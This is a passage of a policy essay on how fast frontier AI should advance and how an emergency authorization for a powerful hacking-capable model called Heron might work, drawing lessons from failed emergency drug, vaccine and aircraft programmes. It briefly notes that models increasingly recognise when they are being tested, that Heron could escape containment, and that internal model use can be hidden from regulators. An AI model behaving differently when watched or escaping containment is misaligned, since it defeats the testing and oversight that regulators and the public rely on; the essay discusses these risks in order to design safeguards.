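Amodei argues that a company can influence its rivals by example. He says that when people turn down a rival's job offer because Anthropic has some responsible practice, the rival becomes much more interested in adopting it. This may work for practices that are cheap to copy, such as publishing risk reports. A delay costs a company sales, so recruiting pressure alone seems less likely to persuade rivals to delay. Amodei wants governments and industry to set the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. But he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian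 states might build powerful AI first.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid falling behind. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could safely give up.

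The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. A delay by the US alone could therefore provide about a year at most. An international agreement might provide years or even decades, but it would need inspections that both countries trusted. These are rough judgements from a group that favours slowing down.

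The group also points out that a lead is worth little if rivals can steal the models behind it. American companies cannot yet protect their model weights against a determined foreign government, so if they race ahead, China could have the same models almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead when the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

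## What would an emergency authorization for an AI model require?

In the United States, an emergency use authorization (EUA) lets people use an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, with conditions and on weaker evidence than approval requires. It is for cases where waiting for full test results may do more harm than going ahead without them. Americans received the first COVID-19 vaccines under EUAs. A similar permission could give software makers early access to a model like Heron, but an EUA is an exception to a ban on unapproved products, and the United States has no such ban for AI models.

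### The American test

The process starts with a political decision by the health secretary, who must declare under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The declaration can rest on a domestic emergency, a military emergency, a public health emergency that affects national security, or a "material threat" that the homeland security secretary has identified. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. These grounds mostly concern biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents, and none mentions cyberattacks.

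The FDA then judges each product separately. It can issue an EUA only if it concludes that:

- the agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease
- it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against that disease
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists

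"May be effective" is a lower standard than the FDA uses for ordinary approval, as the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains. The evidence can include animal and laboratory studies, but the FDA can ask for more, as it did with the COVID-19 vaccines. An approved alternative counts as unavailable if supplies cannot meet the need, and as inadequate if, for example, it comes only as a tablet and some patients cannot swallow pills.

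The FDA must also attach certain conditions, as far as the emergency allows. Doctors and patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorization and how much about its risks remains unknown, and patients must be told that they may refuse it. The manufacturer must keep records, and side effects must be monitored and reported. The FDA may also limit who distributes, administers and receives the product.

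An EUA lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The FDA can revoke it if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health otherwise requires it. After a year, the government must tell the company in writing what is preventing full approval and what each side has to do about it. This puts some pressure on the company to finish its studies but sets no deadline. The FDA says it may reconsider an EUA if the company stops working towards approval.

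### Europe's conditional authorization

The European Union has a procedure with firmer dates. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) lets a company get a conditional marketing authorization before it has complete clinical data. This authorization is a real licence to sell the medicine and does not require a declared emergency. It is available for medicines for serious or rare diseases and for products for public health emergencies.

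The medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks, the medicine must address an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it immediately must outweigh the risk from the missing data. It must also be likely that the company can supply that data later, which the American test does not require. In an emergency, the EU can also accept incomplete laboratory, animal or manufacturing data.

A conditional authorization lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and report on the studies it still owes. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the list of these studies and their deadlines. The company must also submit safety reports at least every six months. Once it has met its obligations, it can get a full authorization.

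According to BioPharm International's summary of an EMA report, companies met about 70% of these obligations without a deadline extension, and took four years on average to produce the data for a full authorization.

Europe is also adding a procedure closer to an EUA. A draft from the Council of the EU (2024) would let the Commission grant a temporary authorization during a public health emergency. The law firm Covington noted that the authorization would lapse as soon as the Commission declared the emergency over. Negotiators agreed on the wider reform in December 2025, and it applies from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

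### An exception needs a rule

A drug company accepts the conditions of an emergency use authorization because it cannot otherwise sell the product. An American AI developer can release a model without approval, so neither granting nor revoking an emergency authorization would change what it can do. The government could make a voluntary authorization more attractive by adding contracts or protection from lawsuits, but a developer that disliked the terms could still release its model without authorization. In June, the government approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, but it relied on a request to OpenAI to do so.

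An exception would make more sense in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mainly cover matters such as political content, discrimination and reliability, so an emergency authorization would excuse a developer from tests that reveal little about catastrophic risk.

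Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that an American approval requirement would need a new law from Congress, because courts do not let agencies claim such broad powers without clear permission. They think the requirement would probably survive a free speech challenge, and are more worried that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. Congress could reduce that problem by writing the emergency test into the law, so the agency would not have to write new rules during a crisis.

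### Is frontier AI ready for approval regulation?

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identified six conditions that make this workable for drugs. They concluded that frontier AI might not meet them yet, but that better tests and new policies could change that. The table compares drugs with frontier AI in 2026.

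| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule stays the same | Partly met: the weights can be fixed, but new tools and further training change the risk |
| Identifiable firms | Developing a drug is costly, and patents reveal who is doing it | Mostly met for the largest models, but not for people who modify open weights |
| Measurable risks | Many side effects are well known | Partly met for hacking ability, poorly met for behaviour |
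| Observable testing | Companies register drugs before human trials | Partly met: outsiders depend on what developers disclose |
| Observable development | A new drug is hard to sell in secret | Partly met for large training runs, poorly met for internal use |
| Suitable industry structure | A manageable number of firms, with doctors and insurers to help police them | Partly met: there are few firms, but also few supporting institutions |

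The product that an emergency authorization would cover is hard to define. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a regulator that approved weights alone would treat them as one product. It would do better to approve a package of weights, tools and safeguards, and to list the changes that need a new review. A regulator may also need to start work before that package exists, because someone could steal the model before its release.

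Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so they have good reason to keep the FDA's trust for the next application. The same incentive would help an AI regulator, because frontier developers would need approval far more often. Anthropic alone announced at least five models or pairs of models in seven months this year.

AI lacks the network of people around the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would have about 185 staff if it were fully funded for its assigned work.

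Carpenter and Ezell consider risk measurement perhaps the most important gap. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how often it happens. AI testers cannot put a probability on a disaster that has never happened, and red teaming covers only scenarios somebody has imagined. Regulators had the same problem before 2008, when bank stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

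Since 2024, testers have become able to show convincingly that a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, but tests of behaviour have become harder to interpret because models more often recognise that they are being tested. A regulator could reasonably require strong safeguards for a model with a proven dangerous ability, but it could not honestly certify that the model will behave well.

Observing tests and development depends partly on access. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic show that outsiders can examine a developer closely, even though the company redacted much of the evidence from the published report. Large training runs are hard to hide from whoever supplies the computing power, but internal use is easier to hide. A regulator that waited for an application for release would never have heard of the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

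Frontier AI therefore meets the conditions well enough for a narrow scheme, covering the largest models of a few companies and a few dangerous abilities. Drug regulation also started narrowly. The 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from the market, but companies did not have to show a drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. They did not have to prove a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from disasters in this way is risky for AI, because society might not recover from the worst ones.

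### Gates along the pipeline

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more optimistic, arguing that frontier developers all follow much the same pipeline, so a regulator can put a gate at the end of each phase without forcing them to change how they work. He bases this approach on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews a new aircraft from its design to its use by airlines. Salvador divides an AI model's life into five phases: ideation, before training, training, showing that the model meets the requirements, and after deployment.

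The most unusual requirement is that a developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to apply for a Training Authorization before training begins. The application would describe the model, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the developer's data centres. It would also include predictions of how well the model would perform at successive checkpoints. Overestimating the model's ability would mean paying for unnecessary precautions, while underestimating it would risk a pause in training.

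During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After release, the regulator could order a recall, as the FAA did when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024.

Approval gates are a good answer to some of Carpenter and Ezell's concerns. Developers would have to tell the regulator about a model before training it, and the regulator would know which tests to expect. But gates only determine when someone checks a model, without providing a test that shows it is safe. *Certified Safe* itself describes the lack of such a test as perhaps the most troubling challenge, and notes that a company could secretly use a model internally without approval.

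Some of Salvador's assumptions are also out of date. In August 2024, no model had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, and Salvador expected a new generation every one to two years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest runs grew about 25-fold over the next two years. The same threshold would cover many more models, and each company might reach a gate every few weeks. The regulator would need to raise the threshold periodically and offer a shorter review for small upgrades.

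The gates would also make an emergency authorization faster and safer. The FDA can issue an EUA within hours or days if its staff have already reviewed the data, so it encourages companies to submit data before an emergency. A regulator that had followed Heron since before training could draw on months of results, whereas one that first saw the model during a crisis would have to rely mostly on the developer's word.

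### What would count as the emergency?

The strongest candidate for an emergency is defenders' need for a capable model before attackers have one. Suppose a foreign developer is about six months from publishing the weights of a model that can hack as well as Heron. Defenders have limited time to find and fix flaws in their software, and the government can name the organisations whose software matters most. This resembles the "material threat" in the American law because the danger is identifiable but has not yet arrived.

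The applicant may be helping to create the threat. Building Heron shows rivals what is possible and gives spies something to steal. The government should therefore require evidence about models that attackers have or will soon have. It should not treat Heron's own abilities as proof of an emergency or rely on the developer's forecast. A security agency could declare the emergency and a separate testing agency could judge the model, much as the health secretary and the FDA divide the work.

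The emergency could also become permanent, because defenders will always want the next model before attackers get it. Each declaration should name a specific threat and an end date, so that a later model needs a new declaration with new evidence.

A pandemic is another plausible case, because vaccine researchers might benefit from a model whose biology abilities are too dangerous for general release. An EUA could not cover the model today, because EUAs apply only to drugs, medical devices and biological products. Any AI version would have to keep the number of users very small, since the same abilities could help someone cause another pandemic.

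A commercial race is a much weaker reason, because the company bears most of the loss from waiting. Some rival is nearly always about to release something, so this kind of emergency would never end. A race with China is a more serious concern, but a general release would do little to protect an American lead and could shrink it, because Chinese developers learn from American models. A government that wants a national advantage can use the model in its own agencies without a general release.

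AI can also cause an emergency. Zhang and colleagues report that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Such emergencies usually require taking models out of use, so a law that allows early access to models in other emergencies should also allow rapid withdrawal when AI is the cause.

### Weighing Heron against the alternatives

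Usefulness is the easiest part of the test to apply to Heron. The regulator could give Heron and the best approved model the same set of programs, containing 500 serious flaws already known to experts. If the approved model found 350 of them and Heron found 450, that would be good evidence that Heron may be effective.

It does not show that the approved model is an inadequate alternative. If defenders could find 430 of the flaws by running the approved model ten times as long, Heron's advantage would shrink to 20 flaws. The government might then do better to pay for the extra computing power than to authorize a more dangerous model.

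The developer could instead run Heron itself and send defenders only the results, as Anthropic did when it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. No outsider would then need access to the model. This works for public code but not for a bank or power company that cannot share its software, so the regulator could limit outside access to such organisations.

The balance of benefits and risks differs more from medicine, because Heron could harm people who never chose to use it, for example by escaping. A fact sheet for users would not protect those people. But if Heron turned out to be useless, defenders would have wasted only a few weeks. An AI regulator should therefore relax its requirements for evidence of usefulness, but not for evidence on containment, security and monitoring.

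### A draft authorization for Heron

Suppose Congress has banned the release of models with Heron's hacking ability until a regulator approves them, and the regulator expects to decide on Heron by day 329. Outside testers report on day 149. By then, a security agency has declared an emergency because it expects attackers to have a similar model in about 180 days. Defenders cannot do the work with an approved model, and many of them cannot share their code. The regulator could authorize the full version of Heron on the following terms, with illustrative numbers.

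| Subject | Terms | What they prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One set of weights with listed tools and safeguards, only on the developer's servers | The developer substituting a stronger model, or losing control of copies |
| Users | Named staff at 20 software makers from day 149, and at up to 200 more organisations from day 170 | A gradual slide into general release |
| Uses | Finding and fixing flaws in isolated copies of software that the user owns or has permission to test; no work on building new AI models | People using a security emergency as cover for other business |
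| Information | Each user learns which tests are missing and which failures testers have seen | Users mistaking emergency permission for full approval |
| Evidence owed | Day 179: outside tests repeated on the final version. Day 209: a review of the first 60 days of use. Day 239: results of an independent attack on the safeguards. Day 269: a complete application for approval | Early access becoming a substitute for testing |
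| Incident reports | First notice within 24 hours, full account within five days | The regulator learning of a problem after it has spread |
| Expiry | Day 329, with one possible renewal of up to 90 days | A temporary permission lasting for years |
| Revocation | The emergency ends, a safer approved model can do the work, Heron acts outside its limits, someone steals the weights, or the developer gives false information | Use continuing after the reasons for it have gone |

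Missed deadlines for evidence need automatic consequences. If each of the four items had a 70% chance of arriving on time, as in the European record, and delays were independent, there would be only a 24% chance of all four arriving on time. American drug companies have done worse by another measure, according to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

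For Heron, a missed deadline would stop new users from joining, and the authorization would lapse after another 30 days. The regulator should also be able to reject poor work, so that the developer cannot meet a deadline by submitting an empty report.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents is strict but has a precedent. Zhang and colleagues report that California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

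The reporting deadline should start running when a monitor raises an alert that staff cannot explain. If it started only once the company was sure of the cause, an alert like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June might never reach the regulator. The authorization should also require live monitoring, since the deadline is of little use if nobody is watching.

In Europe, a conditional authorization stays valid while officials consider a renewal. Heron's authorization should end on day 329 unless the regulator has renewed it, because otherwise a slow or understaffed regulator would extend it by default. Renewal should require that the emergency still exists and that the developer has delivered all the evidence.

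If the authorization ended suddenly, defenders could be left with half-finished repairs. American law deals with a similar problem by letting patients stay on an unapproved product after its EUA ends if their doctor finds it necessary. Heron's users could have 14 more days to finish patches they have already started, but not to search for new flaws. This grace period should not apply if the regulator revokes the authorization because Heron has become dangerous.

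The regulator's staff should be able to suspend access immediately, then give the developer a hearing within ten days. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, to avoid disputes over due process. Here, the developer would be entitled to a fair decision but not to continued access while waiting for it.

Under these terms, only defenders would get Heron early, 180 days before the expected approval decision. To sell a filtered version to the public sooner, the developer would have to show that its filters met the ordinary standard, because a threat to hospitals and power companies does not justify early public access to a better writing assistant.

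## How have emergency authorizations and overlapped programmes failed?

Heron's draft authorization relies on the developer to deliver the missing evidence later, and on the regulator to end early access if that evidence is bad. Governments have made similar bargains before. The table lists five medical programmes and one military programme that went wrong, in order of how long it took to stop them.

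| Programme | Start | What went wrong | Stopped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter's polio vaccine | 12 April 1955 | Some batches contained live virus | 27 April 1955 | 15 days |
| COVID-19 antibody tests sold without review | 16 March 2020 | Many were unreliable | 4 May 2020 | 49 days |
| US swine flu vaccination | 1 October 1976 | No epidemic came, and a rare illness appeared | 16 December 1976 | 76 days |
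| Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 | 28 March 2020 | It did not help patients | 15 June 2020 | 79 days |
| Makena, for preventing premature birth | February 2011 | A later trial found no benefit | April 2023 | 12 years |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | 2007 | Tests found faults in aircraft already built | Never | |

Authorities acted fastest when the harm was easy to see. Cutter's vaccine paralysed children within days, usually starting in the injected limb. Hydroxychloroquine and Makena had side effects, but their main fault was that they didn't work, and patients on a useless drug look much like untreated ones. Similarly, people would quickly notice an AI model that shut down a hospital, but might take years to notice one that left weaknesses in the code it wrote.

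### When the released product differs from the tested one

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had inactivated with formaldehyde. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes a programme that overlapped manufacturing with testing. In May 1954 the service published provisional requirements so that companies could make and store the vaccine before a large field trial had produced results. Researchers announced on 12 April 1955 that the trial had succeeded. The government licensed the vaccine the same day, and children began receiving the stored doses within the week.

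The service cleared most batches by reading the manufacturers' records. It had finished its own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half the batches, and tests in monkeys on six. The records covered only the batches that companies wanted to sell, not those they had discarded. Investigators later learned that manufacturers had often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have inactivated all of it. A regulator who had seen the discarded batches would have known that the process was unreliable.

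On 25 April the service heard about a paralysed child in Chicago. Two days later it asked Cutter Laboratories to recall its vaccine, which about 409,000 people had received. In the following month, 17 in every 100,000 recipients developed polio, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 among people who had received other companies' vaccine. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, reports 204 cases and 11 deaths linked to Cutter's vaccine. Of those cases, 79 were in people who had received the vaccine, and the rest were in people who had caught the virus from recipients, mostly within their families. DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, gives a later estimate that the vaccine infected 200,000 people.

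Two lots accounted for 67 of the cases, with a case rate about ten times that of the other lots linked to polio. The successful trial had given false comfort because it tested a vaccine that companies made under close attention, while the public received lots that varied from factory to factory and week to week.

According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the Swedish researcher Sven Gard had presented evidence before the Cutter outbreak that Salk's inactivation method did not work reliably. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, Treanor (2006) says the outbreak had several causes, including a process that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

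The government suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May and began releasing lots again on 13 May under rules that required more sensitive tests and more factory inspections. Better tests of the finished vaccine could not have solved the problem alone, because if one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a test of 100 doses has a 90% chance of missing it. Investigators also suspected one lot from another company, Wyeth, but extensive testing never found live virus in it.

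AI developers can make a similar mistake when they prepare a tested model for millions of users. They may compress it to run it more cheaply, move it to different chips or change its filters, and any of these steps can alter its behaviour. Heron's developer should therefore repeat some of its tests on randomly chosen servers in the live service. It should also give outside testers the results of failed test rounds and abandoned versions, because a file that covers only the final model omits the same kind of evidence that was missing from Cutter's records.

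From 16 March 2020, the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which are blood tests for signs of a past infection, that no regulator had checked. A company could sell a test without an emergency use authorization if it had checked the test's accuracy itself, notified the FDA and labelled the results properly. Shah and Shuren, both FDA officials at the time, explain in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency accepted a looser policy because the tests were not meant to diagnose current infections. The policy was supposed to limit the tests to qualified laboratories.

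*FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found 164 commercial antibody tests on the market under this policy by the end of April. Some companies falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval. Government officials also promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA had considered the risk low because it assumed researchers would use the tests to study how far the virus had spread, but people were using them to make decisions about individuals.

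Even a fairly accurate test can mislead an individual. Suppose 1% of a city's people have had the virus, and a test detects 90% of past infections but gives a false positive for 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people tested, 90 will get a correct positive result and 495 will get a false positive.

On 4 May the FDA reversed its policy and gave companies ten business days to apply for authorization. By then it had authorized only 12 antibody tests and was reviewing more than 200. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints parts of an article in which two FDA officials, including Shuren, called the March policy "flawed". By February 2021 the agency had removed 225 tests from its public list.

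Independent checks could have caught many of the bad tests before they went on sale. The National Cancer Institute built a panel of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without, and used it to check companies' claims. By early 2021, the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests checked this way lacked adequate performance data. The panel was too small to show that a test was good enough for every use, because by the rule of three, a test with no false positives in 80 samples could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. But the panel could have exposed the worst products in March if the government had built it before the pandemic.

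American AI developers currently have more freedom than the antibody companies had, because they can release a model based on their own tests without notifying a regulator. The nearest equivalent to the blood panel is a permanent government team that tests models on secret tasks. The regulator also needs a policy that establishes in advance when a relaxed rule will end. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) recommended that the FDA develop such a policy for unauthorised tests, because it was unclear how the agency would handle them in the next emergency.

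### When the emergency does not arrive

In February 1976, laboratories found that soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed. The article is partly a defence of Sencer's own advice, since he was director of the CDC at the time and had recommended vaccinating the whole population.

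The decision to make a vaccine was urgent because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not restart production for several months. But making the vaccine did not commit the government to injecting it. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested stockpiling it and waiting, but the committee recommended vaccination, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme alongside well-known scientists.

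Vaccination began on 1 October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, but the epidemic never came. Doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number at more than 450, or about ten per million people vaccinated, though some of those affected would probably have developed the syndrome anyway. Officials halted the programme on 16 December.

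As Sencer and Millar argue, the benefit of vaccination would have far exceeded this risk if the virus had been spreading. They also think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for starting to use it in October, nearly eight months after the Fort Dix outbreak, without evidence that the virus was spreading elsewhere.

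The government could have sent the vaccine to the states and waited for a second outbreak before using it. Officials feared that the virus would then spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Their concern was reasonable, because at the programme's actual pace of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 100 million would have taken about 22 weeks. As a compromise, the government could have vaccinated a smaller group first. A survey of experts that autumn found that limiting the programme to people over 25 would give the best value.

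Heron's draft authorization could fail in a similar way. If the security agency's forecast about attackers is wrong, hundreds of organisations will have used a dangerous model to prepare for a threat that did not arrive. To limit this risk, the regulator could approve all 220 organisations and set up their accounts in advance, but let only the first 20 start. The other 200 would get access when new evidence emerged, such as an attack that clearly used a model as capable as Heron.

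Waiting for an actual attack before admitting anyone would be too slow because repairs take a long time, as the backlog of open-source fixes during Project Glasswing showed. Starting with 20 software makers lets the most widely useful repairs begin while keeping the harm from a false alarm fairly low.

### When the evidence comes late

On 19 March 2020, President Donald Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a possible COVID-19 treatment. Nine days later, the FDA authorized it and a related drug, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The FDA later revoked the authorization. Its memo explaining that decision (FDA, 2020) describes the original evidence as mainly laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients and a French study of 20 patients with no randomized comparison group.

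Some of this evidence could have been checked more carefully at the start. FDA reviewers later found, without needing a new experiment, that researchers had made a misleading comparison. Laboratory studies had measured how much drug was needed in the fluid around infected cells to stop the virus. The researchers compared this with the total amount of drug in lung tissue, even though much of that drug is inside cells. A fairer comparison showed that the authorised doses were probably too low to work, and that doses high enough to work would have been too toxic.

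How far politics influenced the decision is disputed. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* reports that critics accused the agency of giving in to Trump. The FDA's memo gives other reasons, including that doctors were already using the drugs widely and demand was causing supply problems. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that Rick Bright, a health official who had been moved out of the agency that requested the authorization, objected that some imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected. The FDA said it had tested samples of these drugs.

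The emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine required hospitals to report their patients' outcomes. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of the drug, but the government had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. About 32% of them had died. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell from this figure whether the drug helped, harmed or did nothing.

A British trial called RECOVERY tested hydroxychloroquine by randomly assigning patients to receive either the drug or usual care. In preliminary results, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but a meaningful benefit was very unlikely. The investigators announced the result on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorization ten days later. The trial needed only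 about one patient for every 500 courses that the American stockpile sent out. If the government had made random assignment a condition of supply at some large hospitals, it could have collected useful evidence from the start.

Anthropic's Glasswing updates mostly reported how many flaws partners found, which does not show how many they would have found with an older model. Heron's developer could run a comparison when it expands access to 200 more defenders. If 400 suitable organisations apply, it could choose 200 by lot and give the others extra computing time on the best approved model. After four weeks, it could compare how many serious flaws each group had fixed. It should also collect usage records automatically, because busy defenders may fill in forms no more reliably than busy hospitals did.

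Makena shows what can happen when a regulator approves a drug on the promise of a later trial. The drug is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it is likely to help. That sign came from a trial that ran from 1999 to 2002, in which women who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks than women who did not. The company had to run another trial to find out whether the drug also made babies healthier.

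The second trial enrolled 1,708 women and took nearly a decade. In March 2019, the company announced that 5.4% of babies in the Makena group had died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. The drug also did not reduce premature births. In October 2019, the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit, but split 9 to 7 on whether to withdraw the drug.

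The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which was held two years later. The FDA made its final decision in April 2023, four years after the company announced the trial's failure. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market. In earlier cases, companies had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made clear it would order removal.

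Approval had delayed the evidence. The FDA's drug centre explained in a briefing for the hearing that American women had little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when their doctors could prescribe Makena. The company proposed another trial, focused on women at higher risk. The centre replied that this trial would take at least as long as the last one and could not realistically happen in the United States while the drug was on sale. Meanwhile, women would continue to receive up to 20 injections per pregnancy, with a risk of blood clots and no demonstrated benefit.

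The company's best argument was that Makena was the only approved treatment for a serious condition. But a drug that does not work isn't a useful treatment, and keeping it on the market can discourage research into better ones. The FDA could have reduced the problem by requiring the company to recruit most of the women for the second trial before approval, and by setting a date on which approval would end unless that trial succeeded.

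An AI developer that promises a human uplift study after release would face the same recruitment problem. Once Heron is on general sale, researchers will struggle to find people willing to work without it for the comparison group. The developer may also lose interest in the study when it releases a better model a few months later. It should therefore finish the study during staged access, when many people still cannot use Heron. The draft authorization's automatic end on day 329 would prevent a long dispute like Makena's, in which the drug stayed on sale until the regulator had won its case.

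### When stopping becomes too expensive

The F-35 fighter is an example of building a product while still testing it. The US government began buying production aircraft in 2007, within about a year of the first test flight. It approved full-rate production only in March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

Testers kept finding problems with the F-35 fighter that affected aircraft already built. In November 2010, a main structural part of one version cracked in a ground test after about 1,500 simulated flight hours, although the aircraft was supposed to last 8,000. Engineers had to change the design for new aircraft and plan repairs for existing ones. GAO warned in 2013 that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before it finished developmental flight tests. Refitting early aircraft was then expected to cost about $1.7 billion. Frank Kendall,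 then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, had already called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

The repair bill was only about 3% of the planned purchase, so on its own it does not prove that the schedule was a mistake. Less visibly, each new aircraft made the programme harder to stop. Air forces had trained pilots and retired older aircraft to prepare for the F-35, and suppliers had hired workers to build it. The government could have bought only a few aircraft a year until the main structural and flight tests were complete. It did eventually slow its purchases, but by then it was already committed to the aircraft.

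AI developers can repair some faults much more easily than aircraft manufacturers can. A new filter can reach every copy of a hosted model within hours, whereas mechanics have to refit aircraft one at a time. But a fault in the weights may require weeks of further training, and customers may have built products that depend on the current version. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June shows that authorities can interrupt a hosted model, but a suspension becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and other companies come to rely on the model.

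Concern for reputation can also make a programme hard to stop. In their lessons from 1976, Sencer and Millar write that making a programme a presidential initiative makes it harder to change or end. A chief executive who has promised customers a release date, or a minister who has praised a model as essential to national security, is in a similar position. This is another reason to set Heron's stopping rules before the first users get access and to have someone outside the sales and product teams decide whether to restart.

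### When caution did the harm

These six cases were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often fast programmes go wrong. The FDA authorized COVID-19 vaccines under the same emergency power it used for hydroxychloroquine. Harm from delay is also harder to count than harm from a rushed programme. Investigators could trace many of the Cutter cases to a particular lot, but they could not distinguish a polio case caused by a delay in vaccination from any other polio case.

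The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 because people with AIDS had been dying for years while promising drugs went through lengthy trials. Requiring complete evidence for every drug would have prevented the system's later failure with Makena, but it would also have made patients with fatal diseases wait longer for drugs that worked.

Both kinds of error occurred within a few months with COVID-19 diagnostic tests, which detect a current infection. The FDA expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs, but many public health laboratories could not use it for weeks, and no other test was authorised for much of February 2020. Because the FDA had little direct contact with these laboratories, it was slow to realise how little testing they were doing. One developer told the inspector general that the requirements before 29 February were so demanding that it could not apply.

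On 29 February 2020, the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own Covid-19 tests before applying for authorization. This made more tests available, but the agency later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications from these laboratories. The inspector general could not determine the overall effect on public health. A faulty test may be better than none if it finds many infected people, but people who get false negatives may return to work while infectious.

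The FDA's shortage of reviewers made this worse. Staff who normally handled about 100 applications for such tests a year were receiving more than 100 a month, many of them poor. An AI regulator could also fall behind if several companies applied at once or if a fault in its own test system delayed every release. It should be able to call on approved outside testers, so that one team's failure does not hold up all releases. It should also be able to reject a weak application quickly instead of spending weeks helping the developer fix it.

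Slow decisions continued to cause problems after the first wave. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Improving the FDA* argues that FDA delays kept rapid home tests scarce and that the agency could have moved faster without sacrificing safety. It suggests, for example, reconsidering whether companies need trials to show that people can use the tests correctly. Dropping these trials may be reasonable for a simple nasal swab, but the antibody tests show why some independent check of accuracy should remain.

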